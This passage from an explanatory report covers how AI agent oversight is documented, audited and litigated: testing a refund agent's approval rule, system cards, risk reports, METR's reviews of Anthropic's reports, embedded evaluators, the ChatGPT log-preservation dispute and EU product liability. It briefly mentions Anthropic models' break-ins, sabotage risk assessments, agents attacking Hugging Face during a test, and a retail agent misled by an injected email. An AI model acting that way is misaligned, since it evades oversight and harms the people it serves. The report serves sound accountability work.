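| Singapore's framework and NIST's work | Nobody | Traceable records of agents' actions, as advice | No fixed period | No right of access | Voluntary |

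## How oversight documents are written and reviewed

The documents that the AI Act requires companies to keep for ten years are largely people's statements about an AI system. An auditor can check such a statement against the logs only if the writer specified what it covers and what evidence supports it.

### One claim about the refund agent

Suppose the retailer's risk team writes a quarterly report on the refund agent for the board. One entry deals with the approval rule.

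| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A person approved every refund above €500 |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March |
| Systems | The refund agent's service account; not refunds that staff issue themselves |
| Evidence | Payment records, matched with approvals in the harness log |
| Exceptions | Blank until the team has tested the claim |
| Signed by | Head of customer operations |

Stating the period and systems covered keeps readers from applying the claim too widely, for example to a new version of the agent released in May. The signature makes one person answerable for the claim. The signer should have seen the exceptions and have the authority to fix their causes.

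The team tests the claim by starting from the payment system's records, because starting from the approvals would miss any payment that skipped the check.

```
SELECT p.payment_ref, p.amount, p.paid_at
FROM payments p
LEFT JOIN approvals a
  ON  a.payment_ref = p.payment_ref
  AND a.decision = 'approved'
  AND a.approver_type = 'person'
  AND a.decided_at <= p.paid_at
WHERE p.source = 'refund-agent'
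  AND p.amount > 500
  AND p.paid_at >= '2026-01-01'
  AND p.paid_at <  '2026-04-01'
  AND a.payment_ref IS NULL;
```

This query lists every payment above €500 that has no earlier human approval in the log. Suppose it returns one of 640 payments above €500, a €730 refund on 14 February. The change log shows that an engineer switched off the approval check for 20 minutes that morning while he repaired the supervisors' screen. The claim is therefore false as written. The team should also find out how many people can switch off the check, and whether anyone else has to agree first.

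The query shows that the other 639 payments each have an approval entry, but not that the named supervisor made it. The team draws 60 of them at random and compares each with the staff rota. One approval came from the account of a supervisor who was on leave, because a colleague had used her login. This doesn't contradict the claim, since a person did approve the refund, but the approval record has the wrong name and the colleague may not have had the authority to approve refunds. One case in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, or roughly 50 of the 639, so the team should compare all 639 with the rota.

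An accurate entry would read: "A person approved 639 of 640 refunds above €500. The agent paid the other without approval while an engineer had the check switched off. At least one approval carries the wrong supervisor's name."

The 3 March refund counts as one of the 639, not as an exception, because a supervisor approved it before the agent paid. The board could therefore read a complete and truthful entry on this rule and not learn that €1,840 went to a stranger.

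### Existence, operation and effect

An auditor can check that the approval rule exists by reading the harness code and submitting a test refund of €501. This takes a few minutes and shows only that the rule worked that day. To check that the rule worked all quarter, the auditor needs the query and the sample, which found the 20-minute gap in February. Accountants make the same distinction when they report on a service company's controls. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

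Neither check shows whether the rule prevents wrong payments. To test this, the retailer could plant 40 refunds in which the account does not match the order. Suppose supervisors stop 2 of them when the screen omits the account number and 33 when it shows the number. The old version of the control, which omitted the number, would then have prevented almost no wrong payments, even though supervisors carried it out almost every time.

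Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where an assistant drafts clinical notes and doctors are supposed to review them. To investigate missed follow-up appointments, the hospital would need to know how often doctors accepted drafts with few changes. A high rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the doctors aren't reading them. Planting errors in test drafts would help distinguish between these explanations.

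Many compliance documents mainly describe the controls a company has set up. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), from the UK standards body BSI, announced BS EN 18286, a standard for the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. It covers areas such as risk management, traceability and human oversight. A provider that follows the standard will have documented procedures for each area, but an auditor would need records of daily work to check whether staff follow them. BSI also reports that only 24% of business leaders said their organisation had an AI governance programme. BSI sells standards and certification, so it has an interest in that finding.

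### The main kinds of document

A **system card** describes a model or product at release, including its abilities, its safety tests and their results. It draws mostly on tests run before release. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, also included results from a survey of staff who had used the model internally. Developers sometimes add results from outside testers. OpenAI has given such testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and those who tested GPT-5 examined areas such as deception and hacking.

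A **risk report** covers a company's models and safeguards together and estimates how much danger remains. Anthropic's August 2026 report divides its analysis by type of risk and by model. It can draw on both tests and internal use. The report covers events up to 15 July, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic didn't find the break-ins by its models until after that date, when searching its own transcripts, so a reader can't assume that the risk estimates account for them.

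A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power wrote safety cases long before AI companies did. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage has much the same form, although Anthropic calls it a risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic argued the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and defined which future models the argument would cover. Safety cases rely heavily on tests, because a developer usually needs the argument before it deploys a model.

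An **incident report** explains one event and draws almost entirely on records of what happened. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack is an example, although the agents were taking an internal test, not serving customers.

An **audit report** gives an assessor's own findings about a company's conduct or controls. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes close to this, but it assesses risk instead of compliance with a set of rules. METR examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The report gives exact dates for the assessment, 16 February to 16 March, and states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise.

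### What agent developers publish

Few companies that sell agents publish documents like these about the agents themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The developers of only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent rather than the underlying model.

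The index relies mainly on public information, so some developers may have run tests that they show only to customers. It also describes agents as of the end of 2025. Even so, the missing documents matter to buyers, because most of the agents run on a few models from a few large developers, and a model's system card does not cover which tools an agent has or which actions need approval. In the retailer's case, the model's system card could not have covered the mail tool that let a stranger's email into an order file.

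### Who reviews the documents

Internal auditors are employees outside the team that runs the agent, and they usually report to the board. They can see most of the records and return every quarter, but their employer decides whether to act on their findings. Outside assessors are more independent, although the company normally agrees the scope of the review with them and often pays them. A regulator can demand records and impose fines, but it can't examine every system. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the provider assesses its own compliance before release.

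An influential design for internal audits of AI came from Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They drew on practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance, and proposed five stages:

1. **Scoping:** decide what the audit covers and what harm the system could do.
2. **Mapping:** identify the people involved and how the system was built.
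3. **Artifact collection:** gather the design documents, data descriptions and model cards.
4. **Testing:** try to make the system fail, and rank the risks.
5. **Reflection:** agree on repairs and write a summary report.

For the refund agent, mapping could have revealed that anyone who knew an order number could get text into the model's input. But Raji and colleagues designed the process mainly for the period before release. An audit in January would have missed the faulty March update to the order tool unless the retailer had repeated the tests after each change.

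The audit trail proposed by Ojewale and colleagues is more continuous. Their software prompts staff to log approvals, rule waivers and attestations (formal statements such as "testing is complete"). A company can also require the log to show an approval before each completed deployment, so that an auditor can find unapproved releases with a query.

On 14 February, this system would have prompted the engineer to record a waiver with his name, the reason and a time limit. An auditor could then have distinguished an authorised exception from a fault or an attempt to avoid the rule. This works only if the engineer uses the system, so the retailer should configure the harness to keep the check on unless a waiver has been recorded. The design also logs auditors' access to exported evidence, so the company can later show who saw which records. Ojewale and colleagues built only a small working version,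 and say researchers still need to study how auditors would use such audit trails.

### Published reviews of risk reports

METR published reviews of three Anthropic risk documents between October 2025 and May 2026. In this kind of review, the developer makes an argument and the reviewer tests it. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report for the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

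The most critical of the three is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the automated tests were no longer informative because the model had become too good at them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

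The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which would not support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, especially if the company contacts only those whose answers were worrying. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never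 directly answered the question, so the accurate result after the follow-up was that 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%.

METR rated the reasoning behind each major claim separately from the claim itself.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
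| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR doubted the second claim because a model could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, for example if people chose the direction and AI did the rest. It agreed that the overall risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) writes in its summary that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

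METR expected Anthropic to correct the report in response to the review, so it prepared a second version that dropped the complaint about the miscounted answer. But the process was slow, running from 6 March to publication on 8 May, and the conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Even an unused veto matters, because readers can't know whether developers have blocked other, more critical reviews. Not every report gets an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request one but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi.

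### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment on 12 September. An evaluator with that access could look for evidence the company had not thought to include in its report.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Financial auditors work under similar restrictions, because a firm that fears losing other contracts may soften its findings.

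By October the argument had moved to who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports. The companies have a genuine interest in protecting trade secrets, but a reader may need the same details, such as how a company trained a model, to judge the risk.

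Anthropic also gave a METR team of six employee-level access that month. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the step but argued that six people cannot audit such a company, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A small team can still test particular claims well, as long as it chooses which records to examine and reports what it didn't examine.

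OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers four organisations with different tasks.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
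| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks on site; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

This falls short of an employee's access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects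 to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons that include security and intellectual property.

Some of the terms protect readers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something that it cannot establish independently, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, although readers still won't learn what the employee said.

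As the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a more basic gap is that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI announced that it would pause a run if staff could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. To check whether it does so, an assessor would need the times of every severe alert, staff response and pause over several months. METR will see monitoring records for one training run, which may include some of these times, but its agreed task is to assess the model's behaviour.

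### The auditor clause in the White House accord

In late September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices. The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks this promise.

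OpenAI has presented its pilot as part of keeping that promise. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes the commitment as one to independent assessments of its safety controls. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests fits that description well, and METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, would too if METR and OpenAI agree on its scope. Goodfire's work looks more like technical help. thezvi thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the accord but argues that it does not satisfy Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

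The clause is hard to apply more strictly because the field has no common method for outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that such assessment is relatively new, that few organisations can do it rigorously and securely, and that approaches vary among both developers and assessors. One signatory could therefore hire a firm to read its policies for a week, another could give a resident team access to months of alert records, and both could say they had complied with the clause.

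## How legal exposure affects what is kept and written

An outside assessor normally sees only the records a company agrees to show, but someone who sues the company can ask a court for the rest. Companies know this, and it affects how long they keep logs and how frankly their staff write.

### How a log becomes evidence

The United States has detailed rules on electronic evidence, and the largest dispute over AI logs is taking place there. Its federal courts require a company to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which can be long before anyone files one. For a US retailer, a complaint like the 9 April one about a missing refund might be enough. The retailer's lawyers would then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting anything related to the matter. Someone also has to apply the hold to the software that automatically deletes old logs.

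Once a case begins, each side can demand records that are relevant and proportionate to what is at stake. The customer's lawyer could ask for the 3 March transcript, and perhaps for the records of every refund in which the agent took an account number from an email. The lawyer could also subpoena the company that supplies the model. In much of continental Europe these rights are narrower, and a party often has to identify the particular document it wants.

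Whoever offers a log as evidence must show that it is what they claim it is. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify in writing that a system produces accurate records, or that a copy's hash matches the original, so an engineer often doesn't have to testify. The other side can still argue that an entry was false when the software wrote it.

If a company loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable or deciding the case against the company, require a finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. A company normally faces no penalty for deleting records on an ordinary schedule before its duty to preserve them begins, so a short schedule protects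 the company only if it adopts the schedule early and follows it consistently.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. A dozen similar cases are now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang has ruled on much of the evidence. ChatGPT's logs matter because they could show how often the chatbot reproduced articles.

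In January 2025, Wang refused the newspapers' request that OpenAI preserve all its output logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

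In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that this would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

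OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company wrote that it would keep storing some data from April to September of that year because the Times was still demanding it. Only a small legal and security team could see this data.

Preserving the chats did not give the newspapers access to them. The Decoder reported that the newspapers wanted 120 million chats and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it estimated would take 12 weeks to prepare, compared with 36 for the larger set. OpenAI later proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

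OpenAI challenged that order as well. In a November letter, it argued that a case in which Anthropic had offered five million prompts and outputs set no precedent, because the judge in that case never had to rule on the question (OpenAI, 2025). Stein affirmed Wang's decision on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

The sample is random and runs from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that it omits business and API customers (companies that connect their own software to the model). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it also omits temporary and deleted chats.

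Those omissions matter more than the sample's size. If ChatGPT had copied an article in 1 chat in 100,000, a random sample of 20 million chats from complete logs should contain about 200 examples. If users had deleted half of the chats with copied articles and kept all the others, the sample would contain about 100 examples. That would suggest a rate of 1 in 200,000, and a sample of 120 million would give the same wrong rate.

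The period the logs cover also matters. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Later logs would probably make copying look rarer than it was before the filter. She also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal, but postponed a decision on sanctions.

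The newspapers filed a new motion for sanctions on 9 July, in which the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI misrepresented its ability to search its training data, and that it already had other collections of anonymised, searchable logs when it persuaded the court to accept the 20 million logs. Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that the motion also accuses the company of destroying millions of chat histories. She writes for the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. The motion relies on an OpenAI witness's testimony in April, but his admissions are redacted in the public version.

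OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In August, it denied violating a preservation order and asked the court to reject sanctions that could bar it from relying on the 20 million chats, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). By mid-November, the court had apparently not ruled on the motion or decided the main question, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. In September, both sides had asked for a ruling without a trial, and on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

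### What carries over to agents

The logs in this dispute record people's conversations with a chatbot, and the orders do not bind other courts. But the duty to preserve covers any relevant record, so it would also apply to an agent's transcripts and traces.

A lawsuit against a company's supplier can also affect the company. The 2025 order covered API customers unless they had zero data retention. If the retailer had told its own customers that the supplier deleted their messages after 30 days, that statement would have been wrong for months, even though the retailer had changed nothing.

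Handing over agents' logs is likely to be harder than handing over ChatGPT's. The newspapers do not need to know who asked ChatGPT for an article, so OpenAI could remove names and the logs would still be useful evidence. But masking the names and account numbers in the retailer's 3 March session would remove the evidence that the money went to the wrong person. The session also contains emails from people who never used the agent. A random sample of sessions would probably not include this one.

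### What the model's supplier keeps

OpenAI's page on the dispute sets out the retention terms that applied to its products in 2025.

| Product | OpenAI's usual practice | Did the 2025 order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Deletes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Same, with each user in control | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Customer's administrators set the period; deleted chats go within 30 days | No |
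| API | Removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Never logs inputs or outputs | No |

All the deletion periods have an exception for legal duties. Anthropic also had a 30-day default in 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues. Suppliers change these terms, so a company that depends on them should check its current contract.

Zero data retention protects a company's data from orders against the supplier, since the supplier has nothing to hand over. It also leaves the company's own log as the only full copy.

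### Data-protection limits

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can ask for their data to be erased, but the company can refuse if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim.

The retailer could therefore keep the 3 March session while the dispute lasted. Keeping a million others for ten years in case one of those customers sued would be much harder to justify. Under a sensible policy, the retailer would delete ordinary sessions on schedule, move disputed ones to restricted storage, and record why it kept each disputed session and when someone will review it.

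The customer could also use the GDPR to see part of the log without going to court. She can request a copy of her personal data, and the retailer normally has a month to respond. It might withhold the stranger's bank details to protect his rights.

A court order from outside the EU creates a conflict with the GDPR, because it does not by itself make the processing lawful. Wang's order expressly covered data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete. OpenAI warned that storing the data longer would make breaches more likely. But Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data in the first place.

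### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make it easier for injured people to obtain records. It covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

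- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally.

This list does not include a loss of money alone, so the customer whose €1,840 went to a stranger would probably have no claim under the directive. She could still rely on national contract law.

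A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. For an agent, this might mean providing a readable timeline along with a million-token transcript.

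If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Chambers' *Defective by Design*, a legal guide, describes this as a powerful incentive to cooperate. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. One of the directive's recitals gives an example of breaking such a rule: a product without the logging that the law requires. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

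The words "at the defendant's disposal" could leave a gap. A manufacturer that never made a log, or lawfully deleted it before anyone complained, arguably has nothing to disclose, so this presumption might not apply. The directive partly closes the gap by also requiring the court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

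### A claim with and without logs

Suppose a company sells households an agent that controls their heating. In January 2028, the agent turns the heating off while a family is away, and a pipe freezes and bursts. The directive covers the resulting €12,000 of water damage to the house.

| What happened to the log | Likely position of the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| It discloses the log, which shows that the family told the agent to turn the heating off | It has good evidence against a defect, although a court might have expected the agent to warn about frost |
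| It discloses the log, which shows that the agent misread the thermostat after the manufacturer's update | The family can probably prove a defect, and the manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that the fault arose only with the update |
| It has the log but withholds it | The court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer has to rebut this with other evidence |
| It deleted the log on schedule before anyone complained | The court may or may not presume a defect, but the manufacturer has little evidence to offer in its defence |

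The family has three years to sue from when it knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A log deleted after six months could be gone long before that deadline.

Records from other households could matter too. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* recounts a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers could be classed as defective because their product group failed unusually often, without patients having to prove that their own devices were faulty. The family's lawyer might therefore ask how often the agent had wrongly turned off heating in other homes.

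Whether logs save the manufacturer money depends partly on how often its agent is at fault. Suppose it receives 100 claims of €12,000 each and its agent was at fault in 30 of them. With complete logs, it pays €360,000. Without logs, the courts cannot tell valid claims from invalid ones, and the manufacturer pays more than €360,000 if claimants win more than 30% of the cases.

If the agent had been at fault in 70 cases, the manufacturer would save money by having no logs unless claimants won more than 70% of the time. The directive's presumptions raise that win rate, p, which makes keeping logs worthwhile for more companies. The calculation leaves out claims the manufacturer could prevent by using its logs to repair the product. Preventing those claims may be worth more than winning the ones it already faces.

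In the refund case, the customer needs little of the log, so the retailer would probably have to pay her even if it had deleted the log of the entire session. But without that log, the retailer would struggle to explain the loss to its insurer or to argue that the model's supplier shared the blame.

### Proof of care and proof of knowledge

The same record can help a company in one case and harm it in another. A log of the retailer's tests, with the date of each repair, could show that the retailer took reasonable care. But if an engineer had written in January that outsiders could get emails into the order files, a claimant could use her note to show that the retailer knew of the danger and did nothing.

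A manufacturer's knowledge of a defect matters most where a claimant has to prove carelessness. The directive does not require that proof, but it excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An internal note describing the defect would make that defence very hard to sustain.

The newspapers in the OpenAI case have used internal messages in this way. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products, which he called "largely substitutive". Some lawyers think these words badly damage the company's defence, while others doubt they will decide the case.

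Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* describes a January 2023 memo by Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft. The newspapers' brief quotes him as writing that people would soon regard training large models on their work as theft. He also warned that AI products were threatening the suppliers they depended on. A company should want a senior employee to raise such concerns early, but employees who see his memo quoted in court may raise theirs by phone instead of in writing.

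### Privilege in internal investigations

Companies can keep some of what they write out of court through legal privilege. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover what employees tell company lawyers during an internal investigation. A related rule gives weaker protection to material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

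Privilege does not protect the underlying facts. The 3 March log existed before any lawyer became involved, so sending it to one would not make it privileged. A memo in which the retailer's lawyer assesses the chance of losing would probably be privileged. Whether an engineer's report on the cause is privileged may depend on why she wrote it.

In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over an analysis of a data breach, despite the bank's objections. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the analysis from the security company Mandiant, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. Companies have therefore tended to have one team repair the system and another advise the lawyers. This can leave the engineers without the best account of what went wrong.

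Sam Altman has proposed an "AI privilege" that would protect people's conversations with AI systems, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. It is separate from the privilege that covers a company's investigation of its own agent.

### Whether companies write or log less

There is good evidence that legal exposure can make companies write less. In the US government's antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company in 2024 for how far it went to avoid creating a paper trail, though he did not impose sanctions. Google had trained employees to avoid certain terms in their messages, and for years it deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them.

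Investigations of security breaches are similar to those that follow an AI agent's failure. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. It describes lawyers telling investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations, in case a claimant obtained it. The interviews are testimony about common practice and do not measure how often this happens or how many later breaches it causes.

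Both examples concern what people write. The argument that legal exposure also leads companies to keep their agents' logs for less time is more speculative. When the 2025 preservation order became public, Willison suggested that API customers might move to suppliers whose retention terms the order did not affect. That was a prediction, and a customer who did move might have wanted to protect its users' privacy rather than avoid legal claims. A company can also easily hide its motive, because a 30-day retention schedule looks the same whether its purpose is privacy, cost or fear of lawsuits.

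### Protecting candid safety reports

One response is to stop courts and regulators from using certain safety reports against the people who file them. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has done this since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report dangerous events to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator does not use these reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the regulator may still record the violation.

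American hospitals have a similar arrangement under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. They can send analyses of errors to approved safety organisations, and courts generally cannot order anyone to disclose those analyses. The protection does not cover the patient's original medical records.

A law for AI agents could make the same distinction. The retailer would have to disclose the 3 March log, the approval entry and the bank record to the customer. Its engineers' discussion of why the stranger's deception worked, and of other ways to deceive the agent, would go to a protected body that could warn other companies. Engineers could then write freely about faults before they hurt anyone, when warnings are most useful.

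Critics object that such protection can hide facts from injured people. The engineers' analysis might be the only document showing that the same fault had occurred twelve times before, which a customer could not learn from a single log. Companies would also have a motive to label ordinary incident reports as protected. Patients and hospitals in the US have fought over similar protection. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the federal act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse medical incidents.

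The aviation model also fits companies imperfectly. It mainly protects individuals who report their own mistakes, and they are often on board the aircraft and share the danger. A company that sells an agent can profit from leaving a fault in place, so any protection for its reports should be narrow. The protection should not cover the logs, the number and dates of earlier incidents, or the record of who decided to keep the agent running, because an injured person could rarely prove what these show without the company's help.

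## Whether audit records change conduct or become paperwork

A company can keep accurate logs, write careful reports from them and pass every audit while its agents go on making the same mistakes. Long before AI agents existed, sceptics of auditing argued that this kind of result is common. Much of the best evidence on whether they are right comes from elsewhere, including a New York law on hiring software and an experiment with polluting factories in India.

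### The sceptical argument

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors cannot watch every nurse or teacher at work, so they check the systems an organisation uses to control that work. An auditor might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing its surgeons' results, and that the minutes are in order, without judging any of the operations.

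Power thought auditing could fail in two ways. Staff may produce the records auditors want and otherwise work as before, or the audit may reshape their work because they prioritize whatever leaves a record someone can check. His book interprets how auditing developed and does not measure how often either failure occurs.

If Power's account holds for agent logs, auditors will check whether logging is switched on, whether the retention period is correct and whether every large refund has an approval entry. The retailer's 3 March refund would pass all three checks. The retailer might also respond to the loss by adding a field for supervisors to fill in, and supervisors might then spend their nine seconds choosing a reason from a menu instead of examining the refund.

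In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, the safety researchers Rae and Provan (2019) draw a related distinction between safety work, meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and the safety of work, meaning the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is "primarily a performance", which may help prevent injuries but also serves other purposes. *Smoke screen safety*, a critical post on a safety blog, lists the four kinds of safety work they describe. The examples for the retailer are invented.

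| Kind | Purpose | Retailer's example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirm that the organisation values safety | A manager opens each meeting with a reminder about fraud |
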